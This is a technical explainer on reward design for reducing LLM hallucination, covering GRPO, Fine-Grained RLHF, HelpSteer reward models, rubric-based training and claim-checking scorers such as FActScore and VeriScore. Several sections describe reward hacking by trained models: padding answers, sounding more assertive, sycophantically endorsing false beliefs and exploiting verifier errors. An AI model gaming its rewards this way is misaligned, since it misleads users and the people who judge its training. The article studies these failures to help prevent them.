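# Multi-Dimensional Quality Scores as Training Rewards for Reducing Hallucination

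## Hallucination, rewards and how a score changes a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Training on huge collections of text makes those continuations plausible, but nothing in the procedure checks them against the facts. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by a supplied source.

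Developers can use reinforcement learning to try to reduce hallucination. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating may be a single overall score, based on a prediction of which answer people would prefer, or a set of separate scores for qualities such as factual accuracy, detail and relevance. Either way, training reinforces the scoring system's mistakes too, so if false answers are rated highly, the model becomes more likely to write answers like them.

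### Two kinds of hallucination

*Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the input and "factuality" for agreement with real-world knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each kind of error. In the first, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the agency rejected it. A checker can catch this by comparing the summary with the article. In the second, a model describes how hunters wiped out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885. No such animal existed, but nothing in the prompt shows this, so a checker needs outside evidence. A summary is also unfaithful if it adds something the article doesn't support, such as a price for the vaccine, even if the addition is correct.

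Much of the literature instead uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", whose meanings have changed. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), they originally applied to tasks with one source document. An intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source, and an extrinsic one could not be verified from it. Because chatbots often answer without a document, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefined the terms in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta. They define intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the input and extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. Neither definition depends on whether the answer is factually correct. For example, if a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the answer "Tokyo" is wrong but is not a hallucination.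 If a document says the 2024 games took place on Mars and the user asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games were held in Paris.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination against the training data and the input because these are fixed, whereas deciding what is true requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. But searching a model's entire training data for every claim is rarely practical, so rewards use other sources. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data, yet its reward compares each answer with web pages. Such a reward will penalise the Tokyo answer if the pages are up to date. It therefore enforces the broader definition, under which a false statement counts as a hallucination regardless of where the model learned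 it.

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy that assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. In each round of training, the policy generates several answers to a prompt. A scoring system gives each finished answer a number, the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more probable. The reward is the only feedback the model receives, as it is never shown a better answer to copy.

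Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a mathematical tutorial, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the policy's answers. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, where π_ref is a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that the reference model would seldom write. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

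The ideal solution to this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2. With β = 1, the higher-reward answer ends up 1.2 times as likely as the other; with β = 0.1, it ends up 7.4 times as likely. In practice, training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how strongly the result depends on the size of β relative to the spread of the rewards.

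Some researchers drop the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, explains that a learned reward is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. A rule that checks the answer to a maths problem doesn't have this limitation, so the study drops the penalty. Many others who train reasoning models have done the same, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Factuality scores, however, mostly come from fallible models, so the limitation still applies to them. Chen, Asai and colleagues keep the penalty, partly to preserve the correct answers their model already gave.

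### The advantage: scoring answers against one another

A raw reward is a poor guide to what the model should do more of, since 0.7 may be excellent on an obscure question and mediocre on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this by training another model, typically of similar size, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer *i* is

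$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group. Take four answers that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation 0.22.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The optimizer raises the probability of the tokens in the two higher-scoring answers and lowers it for the two lower-scoring ones, in proportion to each answer's advantage. A clipping rule stops the update for a token once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction. If all four answers had scored 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing about quality from the group. *PearlVLA* (2026), a robotics paper that uses the same calculation, describes this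 case.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the answer that scored 0.9 contains nine true claims and one false one, the update makes the false claim more likely along with the true ones. Training makes the false claim less likely only over many groups, because answers with it tend to score slightly lower than answers without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores. Four answers that score 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 lie ten times closer together than those in the table, yet they get the same advantages. If the scoring system is accurate only to within a few hundredths, the model then learns from noise as strongly as from real differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a related bias between questions. If eight answers are each marked pass or fail, the division multiplies their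 distances from the mean by about 3 when they split seven to one, but by 2 when they split evenly. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore gain weight relative to those with more evenly split results.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* to train for factual accuracy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that a model may have the most to learn from a question on which only one answer in eight succeeds, and Dr. GRPO gives such questions less weight than GRPO does.

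The variant also corrects a length bias. Ordinary GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so the penalty per token shrinks as a bad answer gets longer. At an advantage of −1.34, each token carries −0.0134 in a 100-token answer but about −0.0034 in a 400-token answer. Bad answers can therefore grow longer with little to discourage them. In the study's experiments on maths questions, dividing by a constant instead of by the answer's length, and dropping the standard deviation, made incorrect answers substantially shorter than under ordinary GRPO.

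### One score learned from comparisons, or several scores

For general chatbots the reward has traditionally come from human preferences. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A reward model, normally a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns scores that fit those picks. The result is a holistic preference reward. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between the two scores:

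$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

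Adding 5 to every score would change none of these predictions, so a holistic preference reward has no natural zero. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway, but it makes a single score hard to interpret. An answer that scores 2.4 may contain no false claims or six of them. The score implies only that people would probably prefer it to an answer that scores 1.4.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same pairs but replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref). This term measures how far the policy has raised an answer's probability relative to the reference model. Minimising the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no reward model and does not score new answers during training.

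*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between a preference reward and separate reward models with a short answer about boiling water at high altitude. The answer begins with the false statement that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature. In this example, the preference reward gives the whole answer −0.35 without indicating why. The separate reward models give the false sentence +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the true sentence +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, and the whole answer +0.3 for completeness.

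A list of scores is far more informative than a single score, but GRPO needs one number per answer to compute an advantage, so the scores have to be combined. Suppose one answer has a factual precision (supported claims divided by all claims) of 0.9 and a coverage (the share of the points a good answer should contain) of 0.2, while another has 0.7 and 0.8. If the two scores are simply added, the second answer ranks higher, 1.5 to 1.1. If precision is counted four times, the first ranks higher, 3.8 to 3.6. Wu and colleagues use a weighted sum like this, and choosing the weights means deciding what kind of answer to reward.

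### Reward hacking and the problem of long answers

A reward stands in for something harder to measure. In reward hacking, a policy raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or even while making it worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in response to every question. This model is useless, but it scores very well if the reward counts only accuracy and detail.

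The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher reward tends to go with better answers. Stronger optimization then moves the policy towards outputs unlike those the scoring system learned from, where the reward stops tracking answer quality. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also includes under-investment in unmeasured qualities under Goodhart's law. None of this requires intent from the model, because the optimizer favours whatever scores well. The KL penalty helps against the Wikipedia recital, which the reference model would almost never produce, but does much less against a hack that looks like ordinary writing, such as a slightly vaguer answer.

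Long answers are especially hard to reward. A trainer can score a sum with a rule that returns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and can test a program by running it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that no equally dependable check exists for several paragraphs of factual prose. Human checking is slow and expensive, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate the answer) is itself prone to hallucination. Long answers also usually mix true and false claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 50 claims has only about an 8% chance of being free of error and contains two or three false claims on average. Such mixtures are hard for people to judge too, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators struggled to compare outputs that combined several kinds of fault. Many factuality rewards are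 therefore computed by splitting the answer into claims and checking each against retrieved documents, so their reliability depends on the splitting, the search and the checking.

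## Separate quality scores or one overall preference judgement

A trainer must first decide whether to reward a model for one overall judgement of each answer or for several separate scores. Annotators who give overall judgements decide what makes an answer good each time they compare two answers, whereas a trainer who uses separate scores decides this in advance by choosing which qualities to score and how much each one counts.

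### The case for one overall judgement

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to list the reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all affect which story people prefer but none is easy to verify. When annotators compare whole stories, their choices reflect these qualities even if nobody has named them. A list of scores covers only the qualities its designer thought of, so a policy trained on it can get worse in every other respect without lowering its reward.

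Overall judgements also don't require weights for combining separate scores. An annotator who chooses between a more precise answer and a fuller one decides which matters more for that question, and may decide differently for a question about drug doses than for one about films.

Comparisons are relatively easy to collect, too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, explain that good ratings of individual qualities are scarce, because language models often rate answers poorly and human ratings are hard to collect at scale. Reward models that predict several qualities therefore often judge answers less accurately than models trained on large sets of comparisons.

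Comparisons can reveal differences that ratings miss. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer on a five-point scale and also compared answers in pairs. They consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same rating.

However, raw comparisons are noisy. In the same dataset, agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was initially 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. This filtering probably also removed many of the pairs hardest to judge.

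### What people miss when they judge answers

Checking a fact takes more effort than seeing whether an answer is fluent and confident. To measure how this affects overall ratings, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria seemed important, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same outputs. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

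In a further experiment, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who did not see this instruction, marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in the following shares of outputs:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
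| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers marked errors more often in the cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so their percentages are rough, but the crowdworkers evidently missed most of the errors in authoritative answers.

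These crowdworkers were marking factual errors and had instructions to consult Wikipedia or Google, so asking people about accuracy separately is not enough. Hosking and colleagues found the same problem when they showed annotators an answer to a different question. Annotators marked such answers as less factual, even though the mismatch made them irrelevant, not less true. The main advantage of a separate factuality score is that a trainer can base it on a check against evidence instead of a reader's impression.

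Overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), so a policy trained on them could learn to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. It sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

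Length has a similar effect. Annotators in the study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues describe an experiment by Singhal and others in which answers grew steadily longer during training, padded with repetition and empty phrases. Length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

The survey also covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If annotators favour answers that affirm their own views, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. A policy can then earn reward by endorsing a user's false belief, which is a hallucination.

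*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained only on the outcome of each comparison, not on the annotator's reasons, so it tends to rely on features that are easy to detect. In mathematics, for example, it may learn to favour detailed solutions instead of correct ones.

### Fine-Grained RLHF, a direct comparison

With separate scores, a trainer can see when relevance rises while factual accuracy falls, and can adjust the weight given to each score without collecting new data. Each score can also use its own method. A factuality score can draw on source documents or a web search, while a relevance score may need only the question and the answer.

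In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared this approach, which they called Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), with a preference reward. The model had to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, and answers averaged about 65 words. There were 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The policy was T5-large, a small model by today's standards, which they first trained on 1,000 human-written answers.

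Annotators then marked three types of error in this model's answers to the remaining questions:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked within sentences;
- facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support, marked by sentence;
- missing information, marked for the answer as a whole.

For the preference reward, workers from the same group compared four answers to each question, two at a time. Preference comparisons and separate feedback each took about six minutes per question, whereas writing an answer from scratch took about 15. Annotators agreed with one another more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

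Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each error type. The factuality model took the passages and the answer as input, and gave each sentence +1 if it predicted no error and −1 otherwise. The relevance model did the same for shorter segments, and the completeness model gave the whole answer a single score. The weights were 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for each of the others. Each extra sentence with no predicted error adds to the total, so such a reward can favour longer answers.

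The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the relevance model 69.6% of segments. The completeness model identified the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, and the preference model identified the preferred answer in 57.2%. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs. The two tasks differ, and missing information may be easier to recognise than overall quality. Still, a reward model that is only slightly better than guessing gives a policy little to learn from.

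The reward models then scored the trained policies' answers to the test questions. For factuality and relevance, the table gives the share of sentences or segments that the reward models marked as error-free. The completeness score has no natural scale, but higher is better.

| Training | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.749 | 0.513 | −0.053 |
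| Preference reward | 0.781 | 0.482 | 0.101 |
| Separate rewards | 0.816 | 0.513 | 0.139 |

The preference reward reduced factual errors but made answers less relevant. Separate rewards reduced factual errors further and left relevance unchanged. These results are biased towards separate rewards, because the same models supplied the training signal and the test scores. However, human annotators who checked answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors under separate rewards.

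The annotators' overall preferences were less clear. Over 200 questions, they preferred the policy trained on separate rewards 61 times (30.5%) and the policy trained on the preference reward 49 times (24.5%), with the rest tied. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Still, training on the preference reward gave no advantage on the judgement that reward was meant to predict.

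A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the preference reward arrived once, at the end of each answer, whereas the factuality and relevance rewards arrived throughout it. Denser feedback shows the optimizer roughly where an error occurred, which can help even when there is only one quality to score. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to write less toxic text. A single toxicity score for the whole output reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, while scoring the change in toxicity after each sentence reduced it to 0.081. Some of the gain on the question-answering task may therefore have come from more frequent feedback rather than from separating the qualities. Adding up the three scores and delivering the total only at the end of each answer would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

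The preference model was also weak, because it learned from only about 2,800 questions. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on overall preferences. One was right 82.4% of the time on the RM-Bench test, and another was right 73.7% of the time on the JudgeBench test. These are different tasks, but a modern preference reward would probably compare better with separate quality scores.

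The experiment gives firmer evidence about what happens when a quality is missing from the list. Wu and colleagues removed each reward in turn and scored the results on the development questions:

| Rewards used | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.825 | 0.516 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.771 | 0.249 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.640 | 0.716 | −0.177 | 78 |
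| Without completeness | 0.799 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly without using the passages and often hallucinated. Its factuality score fell below 0.735, the model's score before reinforcement learning.

Small changes in the weights also affected the results. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised average length from 75 to 110 and the factuality score from 0.760 to 0.860, but reduced relevance from 0.637 to 0.425. Adjusting the weights gives a trainer useful control, but a reported gain in factuality may partly reflect a choice to accept less relevant answers.

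### Reward models that predict several qualities

A compromise is to collect human ratings of several qualities and train one reward model to predict them all. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, people rate each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings for 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At least three people rated every answer, and the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all annotations to improve quality. Agreement between raters in the final data was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity. Training brings the reward model's score for each quality as close as possible to the human rating.

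Quality scores are easier to interpret than preference scores. A helpfulness score of 4 means perfectly helpful, whatever the prompt, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best preference model produced scores ranging from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark.

The HelpSteer2 ratings also offer some evidence in favour of overall judgements. Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness and only 0.06 with verbosity, so these annotators did not simply reward length. But the same people rated both helpfulness and correctness, and their impression of one may have influenced their rating of the other. Correctness is also broader here than factual accuracy, so a trainer who wants to reduce hallucination should not treat it as a measure of factual precision. Under the original guidelines, in *HelpSteer* (2023), an answer gets the lowest correctness mark if it is entirely false or hallucinated, but also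 if it is irrelevant or does not attempt the task.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their paired data to compare the two approaches on the same prompts and answers. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. A model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4%, one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%, and the best model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7%. Training on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7%, and a final adjustment raised it to 94.1%. The two kinds of data evidently complement each other, but predicting more qualities did not improve overall accuracy. NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contains 40,476 overall comparisons, each with a short written reason.

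A reward model with several outputs still needs a way to combine them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which predicts 19 qualities and uses a small additional network to choose weights for each prompt. Safety can then count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers corrected them:

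$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Here *r_i* is the score for one quality and *r*_verbose is the verbosity score. The researchers chose λ_i so that, on a reference dataset, the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. If λ_i is 0.5, an answer that scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.6 for verbosity ends up with 0.5 for correctness.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the preference model it was built on. The researchers also used more training data, so the design may not account for the whole gain. The network that chooses the weights also learns them from overall preferences. If annotators undervalue factual accuracy, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' study, the network could learn to give it too little weight.

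Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a single reward model, SMORM, which has one output trained on preferences and several trained on ratings, all sharing the same underlying network. They used it to train a small policy on prompts unlike those in SMORM's training data, and to pick the best of up to 405 answers per prompt. In both tests, the results kept improving when scored by a larger reward model. A method that only separated quality from length did not prevent reward hacking. Averaging a preference model with a separately trained ratings model sometimes did worse than using the preference model alone, because the ratings model was weak.

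The preference output of SMORM worked about as well on its own as when averaged with the other outputs. Separate ratings can therefore improve a single overall score even if the trainer never uses them directly. But the larger reward model used to judge these results was trained on human preferences, so the experiment does not show that the answers became more truthful.

### A model that won on its rubric and lost without it

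The best evidence for keeping an overall judgement comes from a study of rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt and checked one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions. A verifier, in this case another language model, decided which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

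$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets the first and last scores 0.7. Adding a paragraph that meets the remaining criterion raises the score to 1. If the paragraph also contains a false claim, the score stays at 1 unless some criterion penalises such claims.

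The researchers compared the trained model with the original using three strong judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the medical run with the more accurate verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

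| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

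The fall in factual correctness could reflect longer answers rather than a larger share of false claims, because judges were to rate answers by their number of errors: 5 for one or two minor errors, 3 for three or four errors and 1 for five or more. Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted individual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01).

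The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where criteria against errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. Without the rubric, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and factual correctness from 4.78 to 4.36. This fits the explanation, but nobody has isolated the cause by training on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give such criteria.

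The study is stronger evidence against incomplete lists of criteria than for holistic rewards. The judges without the rubric still rated five named qualities before giving an overall score, and their instructions emphasised factual errors, so they were closer to using a better list than to giving a spontaneous preference. The researchers also did not train a policy on a holistic reward, so the study cannot show that one would have done better. They ran each configuration only once and used only model judges, though those judges agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts typically agree with one another when marking individual criteria.

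Errors by the verifier caused a separate problem. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint, and measured how often all three strong judges rejected them. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake:

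- accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion (36.0% of cases);
- giving credit for something the answer implied but did not state (34.6%);
- accepting an answer on the right topic that lacked the specific claim (29.4%).

The reward from the weaker verifier kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off, so it could not show when to stop training. The researchers found a signal that needed no outside judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap stopped narrowing at about the time the strong judges' scores peaked. The gap can help a trainer decide when to stop, but it cannot reveal a quality that the rubric omits.

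### Choosing between them

When the main aim is to reduce hallucination, the evidence favours a separate factuality score based on checking claims against sources, because people miss many errors in confident prose even when asked to look for them. An overall judgement is still useful alongside that score, particularly for comparing the trained model with the original, because it can reveal damage to qualities that nobody scored.

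| | One overall preference | Separate scores | One reward model with several outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Simple to collect, but needs many comparisons and careful filtering. One score per answer during training. | About the same annotation time in Fine-Grained RLHF. More computation during training, especially if a score needs a search. | Expensive ratings from several people per answer. Cheap to run once trained. |
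| Coverage of unlisted qualities | Good for qualities that annotators notice. Poor for errors that take effort to find. | None, unless an overall score is included. | Partial, if the model also learns from overall preferences. |
| Diagnosability | Low. The score does not reveal which quality changed. | High, as long as each score measures what its name suggests. | Moderate. Ratings of different qualities can influence one another. |
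| Typical exploit | Longer, more confident or more agreeable answers. | Meeting the listed criteria while other qualities decline, or exploiting a verifier's mistakes. | Raising scores that correlate with length, or exploiting the weakest output. |

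## Scoring the factual accuracy of one output

Most methods score an answer against evidence in the same four steps. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search finds evidence for each one, a verifier checks whether the evidence supports it, and the score is the share of supported claims.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) uses Wikipedia to check biographies written by language models. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a sentence was too large a unit to mark right or wrong. The paper instead splits each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. This average excludes refusals,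 and a one-line answer can score as well as a full page.

The method assumes that it is clear whether the source supports each claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. The first two assumptions roughly hold for biographies and Wikipedia. The third is harder to defend outside biographies, since a wrong drug dose would count the same as a wrong publication date. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

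Wei and others extended the method to many more topics in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It takes its evidence from Google Search, which covers more subjects than Wikipedia and is more up to date. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting text. SAFE then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with a name, and drops claims that are not relevant enough to check.

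Song and colleagues found that SAFE still extracted statements nobody could verify, such as "I am 1000% better", and split some sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House it produced four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns without a separate step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and the verifier reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. It accepts a claim only if the results support every part of it.

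Three annotators compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore is still used, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in Paris. Her courage shines like a lighthouse for young scientists." Curie in fact died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. The two methods might split and mark the answer like this:

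| FActScore | Supported? | VeriScore | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Yes | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Yes |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Yes | | |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Yes | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | Yes | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | Yes |
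| She died in Paris. | No | Marie Curie died in Paris. | No |
| Her courage shines like a lighthouse. | No | | |
| **Factual precision** | **4/6 = 0.67** | | **3/4 = 0.75** |

The answer contains one false claim either way, but its score depends on how the extractor divides it.

SAFE and VeriScore also take length into account. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *P* the factual precision and *K* the number of claims expected of a good answer, then

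$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in all models' answers to the same kind of prompt. For biographies *K* was 26, so the Curie answer has a recall of 3/26 and an F1@K of only 0.20. They point out that this measure favours long answers even where a short one would do.

### How far verifiers agree with people

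Checking claims against a source is a fairly well-defined task for people. Two annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims in Min and colleagues' study, depending on which model had written the biographies. The researchers then compared the human scores with those from several automatic verifiers:

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
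| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and a second, probability-based test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The paper reports an error below 2 percentage points, but that figure uses the best verifier for each model. No single verifier came that close on all three models.

A verifier can also get the average right while misjudging many individual claims. One that marked claims at random would have given InstructGPT 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out over thousands of claims, but a reward has to score a single answer with perhaps 30. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the LLaMA method did. Its averages were still often further off, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, and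 few wrong rejections offset them. A trainer choosing a verifier for a reward should therefore look at its accuracy on individual claims.

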